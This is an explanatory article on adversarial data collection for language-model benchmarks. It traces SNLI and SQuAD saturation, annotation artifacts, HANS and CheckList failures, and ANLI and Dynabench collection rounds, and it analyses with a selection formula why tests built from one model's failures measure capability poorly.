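# Writing Test Questions Against a Model: Does Adversarial Data Collection Fix Failures on Simple Examples?

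## High benchmark scores and failures on easy examples

In adversarial data collection, people write questions or sentence pairs while a particular language model answers them, looking for items that the model gets wrong and other people get right. These hard examples can be added to a model's training data or used as a new test. Interest in the method grew around 2020, largely because models that had reached or passed human scores on the standard tests of reading and inference could still fail on simple examples. One such model usually could not work out who is a writer from "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is."

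### Benchmarks, fine-tuning and two tasks

A benchmark is a fixed collection of examples with agreed answers and a rule for scoring. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish it from the task, which is the skill researchers want a model to show. For example, a particular set of passages and questions, scored by accuracy, is a benchmark for the task of reading comprehension. Bowman and Dahl point out that there is no general way to prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task.

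Benchmark builders in this period usually collected all their examples in one way and then split them into training and test sets. Any accidental pattern in the training set therefore also appeared in the test set, where a model could raise its score by exploiting it.

From 2018, developers usually achieved high scores by training a network in two stages. They first trained it on a huge quantity of unlabelled text, for instance by having it fill in missing words. They then fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on a few hundred to a few hundred thousand labelled examples of the task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best-known model of this type.

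Two tasks account for most of the research on adversarial collection. One is natural language inference (NLI), in which a system reads a text, the premise, and decides whether it makes a statement, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Given "A soccer game with multiple males playing", the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" is true. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the dataset this pair comes from. About 2,500 online workers helped build the dataset of 570,000 pairs. Each worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. MultiNLI followed in 2018. *Lost in Inference* (2024) recounts that it was built in a similar way, but with premises from many kinds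 of written and spoken English. A system that always gives the same answer gets about a third of the pairs right on either dataset.

The other task is answering a question by marking a span of a passage. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had workers write 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. One question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the correct span is "gravity", from a paragraph that describes how precipitation "falls under gravity". The usual score is F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit when the marked span shares some words with the reference answer.

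### How the benchmarks filled up

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates better systems from worse ones. SNLI and SQuAD reached this point quickly. The best system on SNLI scored 78.2% when the benchmark was released. By 2021, leading models could exceed 90%, according to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). On SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues' own model scored 51.0 F1. The best published system reached 77.8 before the end of 2016, according to *NewsQA* (2016), and a publicly available BERT model reached 93.2 by 2020.

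*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) aimed to be broader, combining nine existing datasets, including MultiNLI and a reworked SQuAD, into one average score with a public leaderboard. The average rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 in May 2019. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) put human performance at 87.1. A system passed that score about two months later, reaching 88.4 in early July according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a harder replacement. A Microsoft model later passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE too, scoring 90.3 against 89.8 (*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, 2021).

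Human scores on a benchmark depend on how they are measured. For SQuAD, published human scores range from 80.7 in *NewsQA* to 91.2 in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020). For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts, gave them 20 practice items per task and took the majority vote of five. BERT beat these annotators by more than 12 points of F1 at identifying duplicate questions from the website Quora. But BERT had learned from 364,000 labelled pairs, while the annotators had to guess at labelling conventions that Nangia and Bowman found difficult to write down. On the test items where all five annotators agreed, people averaged 93.7 across GLUE and BERT averaged 83.5. So part of the apparent human-level performance came from familiarity with the dataset.

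GLUE also came with a small diagnostic set of NLI pairs, which experts wrote to cover phenomena such as double negation and quantifiers. In the summer when the main score passed the human estimate, the best result on this set was still only 0.42, on a correlation scale where people scored 0.80.

### Right answers without the premise

A model that lacks the intended skill can still do well if the dataset contains clues to the answers. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested for this by training a classifier on the hypotheses without their premises. The task makes no sense without a premise, since nobody can tell whether "The pets are sitting on a couch" is true of an unknown scene. Yet a simple classifier that uses only single words and short word sequences got 67.0% right on SNLI and 53.9% on MultiNLI, while always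 choosing the most common label gets 34.3% and 35.4%, respectively.

The leak came from the writers' habits. Someone who has to produce three sentences per caption, quickly, falls back on a few tricks:

- For a true sentence, make the premise vaguer: a dog becomes an "animal", a beach becomes "outdoors".
- For a possible one, add a purpose or a cause.
- For a false one, use "nobody" or "no", or have everybody "sleeping", or put in a cat (many of the photographs showed dogs).

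The instructions probably contributed to this. Their sample caption described two dogs running through a field and gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true answer, and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the dataset. Such accidental patterns, called artifacts, are common. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which models that saw only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

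To test how much full models, which also see the premise, depend on artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and items it got wrong. The strongest NLI model they tried scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second for SNLI, and 87.6% and 64.1% for MultiNLI. The lower scores are still about twice chance, so the model had learned something besides artifacts. A correct answer on an item with an artifact also doesn't prove that the model used the artifact, but the split does show that the headline accuracy overstated the model's skill.

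Deleting the examples whose wording gives away the label may not solve the problem, because it can create new clues. For example, if every contradiction containing "no" is removed, "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, running a model while people write the examples, to flag those that rely on overused tricks. Adversarial collection is similar.

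### Three sets of simple tests

Hypothesis-only scores show that shortcuts exist, but not which rule a given model follows. To identify that rule, researchers built tests in which a suspected shortcut and the correct reasoning lead to opposite answers.

The cleanest of these is HANS, from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019). They suspected that NLI models treat a hypothesis as true whenever all its words occur in the premise. Training on MultiNLI encourages this, because its training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the rule and only 261 that contradict it. A model could account for about half of those 261 by attending to a "not" in the premise. HANS therefore consists of 30,000 template-generated pairs in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and only half of the pairs are entailments. A typical non-entailment has the premise "The doctors visited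 the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors."

BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. On the three groups of HANS entailments it scored at least 95%. On the matching groups of non-entailments it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, where guessing would give 50%, and on swaps of subject and object like the one above it scored zero. Scores this far below chance are more informative than merely poor ones because the word-overlap rule predicts them. Linguists scored 97% on HANS and online workers 76%, partly because some templates produce sentences that confuse people too. The workers' errors were spread evenly across entailments and non-entailments, so they probably weren't using the same rule.

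A year earlier, in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) had generated large test sets that each targeted a single weakness. In one, a program replaces a word with its antonym, so the premise "I love the Cinderella story" gets the hypothesis "I hate the Cinderella story." The model that scored 74.2% on MultiNLI scored 15.1% on this test and 21.2% on easy comparisons of numbers, with chance at 33%. Models again tended to predict "entailment" when word overlap was high. Three annotators checked a sample of the antonym pairs, and at least two of them accepted the "contradiction" label for only 86%, so some of the failures are faults in the test. Naik and colleagues also chose their categories by studying the errors of that same model, which makes the stress tests less independent of a particular model than HANS is.

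CheckList, from Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, is a procedure for writing such tests for any language task. The tester fills in a grid. Its rows are capabilities, such as negation, word meaning, the order of events or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Its columns are three kinds of check:

- A minimum functionality test is a batch of very simple examples with known answers, usually generated from a template.
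- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as swapping one place name for another.
- A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a known way: adding "You are lame" to a complaint about an airline should not make it read as more positive.

The model with 93.2 F1 on SQuAD failed 67.5% of the items built like the one about Aaron and Rebecca. It failed every item that required matching "he" and "she" to a man and a woman named in the previous sentence. Its errors on the Aaron and Rebecca items depended on gender as well as negation. When the template made a man the one who is *not* a doctor and a woman the one who is, the model picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it erred 3.2% of the time.

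A model can score well on benchmark items that contain a phenomenon such as negation and still fail simple tests of it. A BERT model for judging whether a film review is positive got 91.5% of the benchmark sentences containing negation right, but failed 84.8% of items like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The published CheckList tables show only a selection of tests, and the sentiment tests were explicitly chosen for their high failure rates. The tables therefore show that these failures existed, but not how much of the language they affect. All the models in these three studies date from 2019 or earlier, so their scores cannot be used as estimates for current systems.

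### Missing examples or missing ability

A model may fail a simple test for at least two reasons. It may be unable to learn the distinction being tested, or its training data may never have required it to. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) describes how to tell these apart by fine-tuning the model on part of the test and checking whether it does well on the rest.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training data, and BERT then scored essentially 100% on HANS with no loss on MultiNLI. So BERT could learn the distinctions, but it is less clear whether it learned anything general. On another group's test of word order, which uses comparatives and a different vocabulary, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on the short non-entailments but only from 26% to 33% on the long ones. In a further run, McCoy and colleagues left some templates out of the added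 data, including the one whose hypothesis correctly restates a passive premise in the active voice. BERT's accuracy on those pairs fell from 100% to zero, probably because the only passives in the added data were non-entailments and BERT had learned a new shortcut from them.

Naik and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale. Adding "and false is not true" to the hypotheses made their models much less accurate. Training one simple model with that phrase restored its score to 68.9%, close to normal, but changing the phrase to "green is not red" lowered the score to 49.0%.

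### Two uses, two questions

Kiela and colleagues cited benchmark saturation and models' failures on simple examples as their reasons for launching Dynabench, a web platform where people try to write examples that current models get wrong. They wanted to use the data both to train stronger models and to evaluate them. Evidence that the data works for one purpose does not show that it works for the other.

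The first question is whether training on adversarially collected examples stops a model from failing on simple ones. Researchers can test this by training otherwise identical models on adversarial and ordinary data, then giving both a simple test that neither dataset was designed around. The episode with passives is a reason to check for new failures as well as repaired ones.

When such a dataset is used as a test, its scores should show whether a system can perform a given type of reasoning, such as negation or counting. Whether they do depends partly on which examples the test contains, and one model's mistakes have influenced that selection. Bowman and Dahl accept that high-scoring systems fail on simple cases, but argue that collecting examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Their objection is about measurement and leaves open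 whether training on these examples helps. A dataset skewed toward one model's errors might be very good training data but a poor test of another model.

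## How writers and a model produce a dataset, round by round

How strongly one model's mistakes shape a dataset depends on how people collect it, especially on what they do with the examples the model gets right. This section follows Adversarial NLI (ANLI) in detail because its collection ran for three rounds, with published figures for each. Researchers at Facebook and the University of North Carolina released it in 2019. Two smaller projects had already tried parts of the procedure.

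### Breakers and trivia writers

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) adapted a computer security contest called Build It Break It. Teams of builders supplied systems for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Teams of breakers studied the systems' answers on a sample of sentences, then took other sentences and changed each one slightly. A breaker might change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", hoping that a system would treat "mad" as negative. The breaker succeeded only if the system got either the original or the changed sentence wrong, but not both, so each success pointed to a fairly specific cause. Breakers had only the systems' earlier answers to guide them and could not see how a system responded to the sentences they were writing.

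*Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) used writers from Quizbowl, a trivia competition in which players interrupt a paragraph-long question as soon as they know the answer. As a writer typed, the interface showed the system's top five guesses and highlighted the words that had most influenced them. In one example, the system identifies Johannes Brahms from the name Karl Ferdinand Pohl, which appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page. When the writer replaces the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, the system guesses Chopin instead.

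In this way 115 people wrote 1,213 questions. They could give up and submit a question that the system could answer. Quizbowl players got 89.7% of a sample of these questions right, against 84.2% of ordinary championship questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The best Quizbowl system of the time had beaten an expert team 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a comparable team on the new ones. Skilled writers could therefore make questions much harder for a machine without making them harder for people.

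### One item's path through ANLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) moved the method to ordinary online workers and a much larger scale. Each writer receives a premise and a required label, worded as "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither. The writer must write a hypothesis that fits this label but that the target model will label differently.

In the second round, one writer received a Wikipedia passage that defines a melee weapon as "any weapon used in direct hand-to-hand combat" and contrasts it with ranged weapons. The required label was "definitely incorrect" (contradiction). The writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."

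The model responds immediately, and the writer sees the probability it assigns to each label. If the model chooses the required label, the writer tries again with the same premise, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. In this example, the model chose entailment, so the attempt succeeded. The writer then had to explain why the model might have failed. The writer's only explanation, that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat and not for ranged combat, justifies the label but doesn't explain the model's error.

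A disagreement between writer and model may also mean that the writer is wrong, so two other workers label the pair. If both agree with the writer, the example counts as a verified failure of the model. If they split, a third worker decides. For the melee item, the first verifier chose contradiction and the second chose neutral. The third chose contradiction, and the item went into the development set (held-out examples for tuning and analysis, separate from the test set used for final scores). The neutral vote was defensible, since the passage describes the intended use of melee weapons and not every use they might have.

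Split votes like this were common. Nie and colleagues' agreement rates imply that one of the first two verifiers dissented on about 28% of the development and test items in round one and 32% in round three. But a linguist who examined 500 development items from each round found only 3–4% ambiguous or debatable.

A verified label can also become outdated. One passage describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film with the same title. Both verifiers accepted the hypothesis "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old" as true, which was correct in 2019 but no longer is.

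Writers earned a standard rate plus a bonus for each verified failure, and pay rose in later rounds as the task got harder.

### Failures in the test set, mostly successes in the training set

After each round, the researchers split the examples into training, development and test sets. The development and test sets contain only verified failures, with the three labels in equal numbers. Part of the test set comes from writers whose work never enters the training data, so that a model cannot score well there just by learning the writers' habits.

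The researchers put the remaining verified failures into the training set, along with the examples on which the verifiers agreed with each other but overruled the writer, and every example that the model got right. There are many correct examples, because a writer who succeeds on the fifth try has also written four hypotheses to which the model gave the required label. The researchers discard an example only when the verifiers cannot agree.

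An estimate from the published counts and error rates is that the target model got about 85% of ANLI's 162,865 training examples right, and that only about 6% are verified failures. Nobody checked the labels of the examples it got right. The training set therefore consists mostly of sentences that people wrote in failed attempts to fool a model, while the test set contains only sentences that succeeded.

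After each round, the researchers train a new target on the enlarged data and start again with new premises.

| Round | Target | Training / development / test examples | Model disagreed with writer | Verified error rate | Mean tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One BERT model | 16,946 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 45,460 / 1,000 / 1,000 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 |
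| 3 | Several RoBERTa models | 100,459 / 1,200 / 1,200 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 |

The researchers trained the first target model on SNLI and MultiNLI. For the second round, they switched to RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, and added the first round's training data and a converted version of FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. For the third round, they also trained the models on the second round's data.

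The verified error rate fell by more than half between the first two rounds, but this can't be credited to the adversarial data alone, because the underlying model and the limit on tries also changed. The limit affects the rate directly, because a writer who never fooled the model added ten correct answers to the count in the second round instead of five. The second and third rounds are easier to compare because they used the same kind of model and the same limit. The third round added news, fiction, how-to articles, and transcripts of court cases and presidential debates, and the overall rate rose slightly. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell modestly, from 8.07% to 6.92%.

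Verifiers confirmed 62% of the model's apparent errors in the first round but only about half in the second and third, so the gap between the two error columns also widened in relative terms. As the model improved, a larger share of its disagreements with writers involved labels that other people would not endorse. Without verification, about half of the later models' apparent errors would have been doubtful.

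The mean time per verified failure was 199 seconds in the first round, 355 in the second and 284 in the third. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an ANLI example at about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Researchers hoped the data would stay useful for longer. Meta AI's 2020 announcement of ANLI called the task "impossible to saturate" because researchers could always add another round. This applies only to the procedure, since each finished test set is as fixed as any other.

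### Three targets for the same reading task

ANLI's rounds change the target model, the training data and the source texts together. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) held more of these factors constant. They collected three separate sets of reading-comprehension questions, each against a different model, and trained all three models on SQuAD alone. The weakest was BiDAF, a 2017 network that predates large-scale pre-training, and the others were BERT and RoBERTa.

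The writer reads a Wikipedia passage, types a question and highlights the answer. The model then marks its own answer. Because two people can reasonably mark slightly different spans, the software compares the two answers by F1, the word-overlap score used for SQuAD. A model answer that scores above 40% counts as correct, so "New York City" is accepted when the writer marked "New York". The writer revises the question until the model's answer scores below the threshold. ANLI's training set includes many failed attempts, but only questions that beat the model enter this dataset.

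Each collection yielded 10,000 training questions and 1,000 each for development and test. Workers first had to pass a training exercise, and the researchers kept checking samples of their work. Three other people then tried to answer each development and test question. If none of them matched the writer's answer, the researchers discarded the question.

| Target | Target's F1 on SQuAD | Attempts that beat the target | Questions that at least one of three people could answer | Human F1 on the final test set |
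|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.5 | 59.4% | 87.95% | 78.5 |
| BERT | 90.3 | 47.1% | 85.41% | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 93.6 | 44.0% | 82.63% | 73.7 |

As the target got stronger, writers succeeded less often. The questions that succeeded were also harder for people, even after unanswerable ones were removed. Human test scores fell clearly in F1 but less regularly in exact matches, which were 62.6%, 63.9% and 58.7% from the weakest target to the strongest. The decline is hard to interpret, because a low score may mean that a question demands more thought, or that it is vague and the writer's answer is only one of several good ones. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that stronger targets make quality and difficulty harder to separate. Quizbowl's experienced writers had avoided this problem, but they were writing against weaker systems, in a format they knew well.

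The questions also shared fewer words with their passages. The longest matching sequence averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the BiDAF collection and 2.0 in the RoBERTa collection. Some of the drop from 3.0 to 2.2 may be because the interface told workers to avoid reusing words from the paragraph.

The 40% rule can also mark wrong answers as correct. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions for a shared task that used the same rule. When asked "What was Eric Fellner working on?", the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". The correct answer was a sequel to that film, but the two answers overlapped enough for the software to mark the model right. The writers counted ten such cases among their questions, while the software credited them with 47 successes, two of them mistakenly.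 They also exploited the model's tendency to give short answers by asking for the "full location" of a television show's plot, expecting the model to leave something out.

All three writers had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, and working alone they took an average of nearly 26 minutes to produce each successful question. They thought many of these questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real life.

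### Dynabench and changes to the recipe

Dynabench turned these one-off projects into a permanent website. It opened with four tasks: NLI, question answering, sentiment and hate speech. A visitor who submits an example sees within moments the target's probabilities and how much each word contributed. Other people then check the example. Researchers can also send paid workers to the same interface. As models improve, the organisers can install a stronger target and open a new round. The share of examples verified as failures also serves as a score for the target.

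Kiela and colleagues used the four tasks to try different ways of collecting:

- For NLI, they began a fourth round on top of ANLI's three, with two models of different architectures as the target. They also asked writers separately why the label was right and why the model might be wrong, the two explanations that the melee writer had run together.
- For sentiment, some workers wrote sentences from scratch while others edited a sentence from a real review. Editing produced more varied language.
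- For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts instead of paying online workers by the item. For about half the entries after the first round, an analyst also made a small change that reversed the correct label, much as the breakers had done in 2017.

Using several models as the target is meant to keep the data from fitting one of them too closely. In *Beat the AI*, even copies of the target model that differed from it only in their random starting point could answer some of the questions the target had gotten wrong. Using several models reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it, since the models may share weaknesses.

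Dynabench reports an error rate of 33.24% for NLI over 170,294 examples. All but about a thousand of those examples come from ANLI, whose own verified error rate is 9.52%. Even if every remaining example were a failure, the combined rate would be only about 10%. Kiela and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the rates from ANLI's own rounds are safer to use.

A further change was to stop requiring writers to beat the model. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) asked workers for five questions per passage and paid a bonus for each one that beat the model, but accepted the others as well. Writing against the model took a median of 61.5 seconds per question, compared with 57.2 seconds with no model in view. However, only 1.86% of the questions written against the model were valid and beat it, compared with 0.63% of those written without it. The rate was low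 partly because the target model was the strongest on Dynabench at the time. Although the writers worked against a model, about 98% of a dataset collected this way consists of questions that did not yield a confirmed failure.

To raise the success rate, the same researchers gave workers a second model that suggested questions, which workers could accept, edit or ignore. In one of the most productive versions, this second model was trained on earlier adversarial questions, suggested an answer with each question, and put the questions on which the target had done worst at the top of the list. The success rate rose to 9.46%, and the median time fell to 44.2 seconds. Including the time spent on unsuccessful questions, workers needed about 11 minutes for each verified failure, down from 81 minutes without help.

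This version is close to adversarial filtering, in which researchers start with an existing pool of examples and delete those that are easy for a model, with nobody writing against the model. Here software makes the first selection, and a writer can then fix a bad question or think of a better one. But the target model's errors have already influenced the material the writer sees.

### What became of Dynabench

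MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for benchmarks of computing hardware, took over Dynabench from Facebook. When it announced the move, it reported more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples. It gave 2018 as the launch year, but Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) gives 2020, which fits better because the platform's first NLI data came from ANLI.

Dynabench's purpose also broadened when MLCommons chose it to host DataPerf, a competition for comparing datasets and methods of selecting training data. MLCommons later combined the two projects in one working group. Its *Data-centric ML* page describes the group's benchmarking as "powered by the Dynabench platform" and still lists adversarial collection among the group's methods.

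Other researchers have used the site to host a leaderboard. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train language models on small amounts of text. All entries went through Dynabench, but nobody had to write anything against a model. The organisers chose the site because it could accept submissions after the competition closed.

*Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and similar systems, calls Dynabench "the clearest precedent" for evaluation that searches for failures and feeds them back into the benchmark. The survey also lists the risk that scores from different versions may not be comparable. Kiela and colleagues had already compared this to annual machine-translation contests, where nobody expects scores from different years to match. They advised testing each new model on all the earlier rounds as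 well as the latest, and on any good fixed test.

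## What a test made of one model's failures can measure

Kiela and colleagues advise testing every new model on all the earlier rounds, which is useful only if scores on those rounds mean something. Each round's test set consists of items that a particular target model got wrong. From this alone, we can work out much of what a score can mean with simple arithmetic, before looking at any real model.

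### The selection formula

Suppose a task consists of several types of reasoning. Type $t$ makes up a share $p_t$ of the task, and the target model errs on a fraction $e_t$ of it. Someone draws items at random, runs the target model on them and keeps only its failures. The share of type $t$ in the resulting test is then

$$q_t = \frac{p_t\,e_t}{\sum_s p_s\,e_s}$$

where the sum runs over all the types. This sum is also the target's error rate on the whole task. A type takes up more of the test than of the task if the target errs on it more often than average, and less if the target errs on it less often.

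The target model scores zero because the test contains only items it failed. Any other model scores $1 - c/e$, where $e$ is the fraction of items in the whole task that the target fails and $c$ is the fraction of items that both models fail.

For example, suppose that 80% of a task is negation and 20% is numerical reasoning.

| | Share of the task | Target's error rate | Target's failures per 1,000 items | Share of the test | Second model's error rate |
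|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 80% | 2% | 16 | 27% | 10% |
| Numerical reasoning | 20% | 22% | 44 | 73% | 5% |
| Whole task | 100% | 6% | 60 | 100% | 9% |

Negation makes up four-fifths of the task but only about a quarter of the test. The second model is worse overall than the target, with errors on 9% of the task against the target's 6%. But if its errors within each type are independent of the target's, it gets only about 6% of the test wrong (27% × 10% plus 73% × 5%). It therefore scores about 94% on the test, while the target scores zero. This is higher than the 91% the second model would score on the ordinary task, because the test contains less negation, which it gets wrong more often.

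If people collect the test against the second model instead, the ranking reverses: the first model scores about 96% and the second scores zero.

A tester who knows every item's type and each type's true share can correct part of this by scoring each type separately and weighting the results by those shares. In the example, this brings the second model back to 91%. The target's score stays at zero because it scores zero on every type. No one can recover the target's error rate from the finished test, because halving that rate on every type would leave the mix of types unchanged and the target's score at zero.

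### How far models' errors overlap

The 94% depends on assuming that the two models' errors are independent. With the same error rates, the second model could score anything from 57% to 100%. It would score 100% if the two models never failed the same item, and 57% if their failures overlapped as much as possible, with the second model sharing 26 of the target's 60 failures per 1,000 items.

A near-copy of a model fails many of the same questions as the original. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three target models on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. On development questions that its original had failed, the BiDAF copy gave exactly the right answer 10.7% of the time, the BERT copy 19.7% and the RoBERTa copy 15.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent of the originals', the copies would have scored roughly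 what the originals did over all the writers' attempts, which was 41%, 53% and 56%. Those rates come from a more lenient rule for matching answers, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. The copies' scores also show that a model can gain 10 to 20 points on such a test without becoming more skilled.

Different models' failures overlap less, but they aren't independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more often. The formula requires the rate at which two models fail the same question, but the 60% figure covers only questions that both failed. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company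 Writer both failed about 22% of the questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A test collected against either model would probably give the other a score near zero.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, come closer to the needed quantity. They measure how often two models make the same error when at least one of them errs, then subtract the rate predicted by the models' error rates and the popularity of some wrong answers. Across 38 recent models and ten benchmarks, the excess averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.086 for the least similar, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. So a model's score on a test made of another model's failures depends partly on how similar the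 two models are. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that model rankings change with the choice of adversary.

The real datasets contain milder versions of the reversal in the example. After Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on SQuAD and all three adversarial collections, BERT did slightly better on the questions written against RoBERTa (54.2 F1 to 52.7), while RoBERTa did better on those written against BERT (65.1 to 62.2). In ANLI's second round, the target was a RoBERTa model. It scored 90.9% on MultiNLI, compared with 86.7% for the older BERT model, but BERT did better on the second-round test, 28.9% to 19.3%. Nie and colleagues point out that scores below the chance level of 33% suggest that writers had found weaknesses common to this class of model, not just quirks of one copy.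 The low scores are good evidence of shared weaknesses, but the ten-point gap is no reason to prefer BERT, because the test was written against RoBERTa.

### Writers look for failures

The formula assumes that someone samples the task at random, but writers choose what to try and learn from the model's answers. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of linguists and computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin approached a contest in which each team had to write 100 questions that would fool a reading-comprehension model. The team listed many strategies, tried each on a small sample of examples and kept the most successful. They skipped passages that seemed too simple and wrote several questions on promising ones. Before the organisers' final check, the model had failed 62% of their questions, the highest rate in the contest.

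One of their passages describes the Grand Ole Opry, a country music show, moving to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked which venue hosted the show on June 13, 1935. The model chose the Dixie Tabernacle, apparently because most of the date matched. The question is about the order of events, but it also contains a misleading date, so a high failure rate on such questions doesn't mean the model fails equally often on ordinary questions about time.

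To describe real collection, $p_t$ must become the share of *attempts* that writers devote to type $t$, and $e_t$ must become the target's error rate on the items they actually write. Both can differ greatly from the values for the task. In the example, if writers split their attempts evenly between the two types and the error rates stayed the same, negation would fall to 8% of the test. If they also found a double-negation trick that fooled the target half the time, negation's share would rise to 69%, even though the target gets 98% of ordinary negation right. The source texts also limit what writers can ask. Kovatchev and colleagues found that questions about time fooled the model very often, but few passages had enough dates and events to support them.

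The mix of question types in a collected test is a poor guide to which types are difficult for the target model, because it also reflects the writers' ideas and the passages they happened to receive. The finished test alone doesn't provide enough information to separate these influences from the model's weaknesses.

### Missing skills and the incentive to be different

Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial test sets in general, whether writers produce the failures or a program filters them from an existing pool. They grant that selecting failures can remove items that are easy because of artifacts. But they hold that a valid benchmark must cover the full range of language and skills in the task, and that a clear gain on it must carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task.

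A test made of failures can miss this standard because it leaves out skills the target has mastered. In the formula, if $e_t$ is zero, so is $q_t$. Suppose the target in the example never erred on negation. A new model could then fail every negation item and get 95% of the numerical ones right. It would score about 95% on the test while getting only 19% of the whole task right. In the Austin team's pilot, for example, the model did well on most types of question, and only a few strategies could regularly fool it more than half the time. The team left the unsuccessful strategies out of its submission, so the 100 questions show little of what the model could do.

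This objection is strongest when an adversarial test is used alone. Running an ordinary benchmark alongside it would expose the model that can't handle negation, and Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on both kinds of data. But adding the benchmark doesn't make the adversarial score easier to interpret.

Bowman and Dahl also object to the incentives such a test creates. A model can lead on it by making fewer errors than the target or just by making different ones, because the test lacks the items that would expose its new errors. They describe how a researcher could exploit this by training a new model only on text the target never saw, so that the two models share fewer mistakes. They call the result "different without being better". They don't report anyone doing this, but the worked example shows that the scoring would reward it.

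### Why a low score does not prove inability

Bowman's 2022 talk *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* extends the argument to people. Anyone who makes some errors, or takes the minority side on some debatable items, could score zero on a test built from those items. Bowman and Dahl give a debatable example, whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but many pedants and regulators have argued for yes. If a test contained only items like this, collected against one careful pedant, the pedant would get nothing right. Checking the answers with other people wouldn't prevent this, because they would disagree with the pedant too.

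*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best systems seem much less capable than they are, and argues that misread adversarial scores are one source of it. Talmor and colleagues, for instance, had cited ANLI's results as showing that language models "do not take into account the presence of negation in sentences". The target model in the worked example could easily be misread in the same way, because it gets 98% of negation right but scores zero on the negation items in the test built from its failures.

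To remedy such reports, Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current ones, and whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it. He worries about credibility as well as accuracy. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who call the system incapable, and may then ignore their warnings about real harms such as bias.

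He concludes that absolute scores on these tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". This is true for the target, which would score zero whether it failed 1% of the task or 60%. It is slightly overstated for other models, because their results still show which items they could solve and, where failures are verified, which they got wrong. But the test can't show how often they would fail on the task as a whole.

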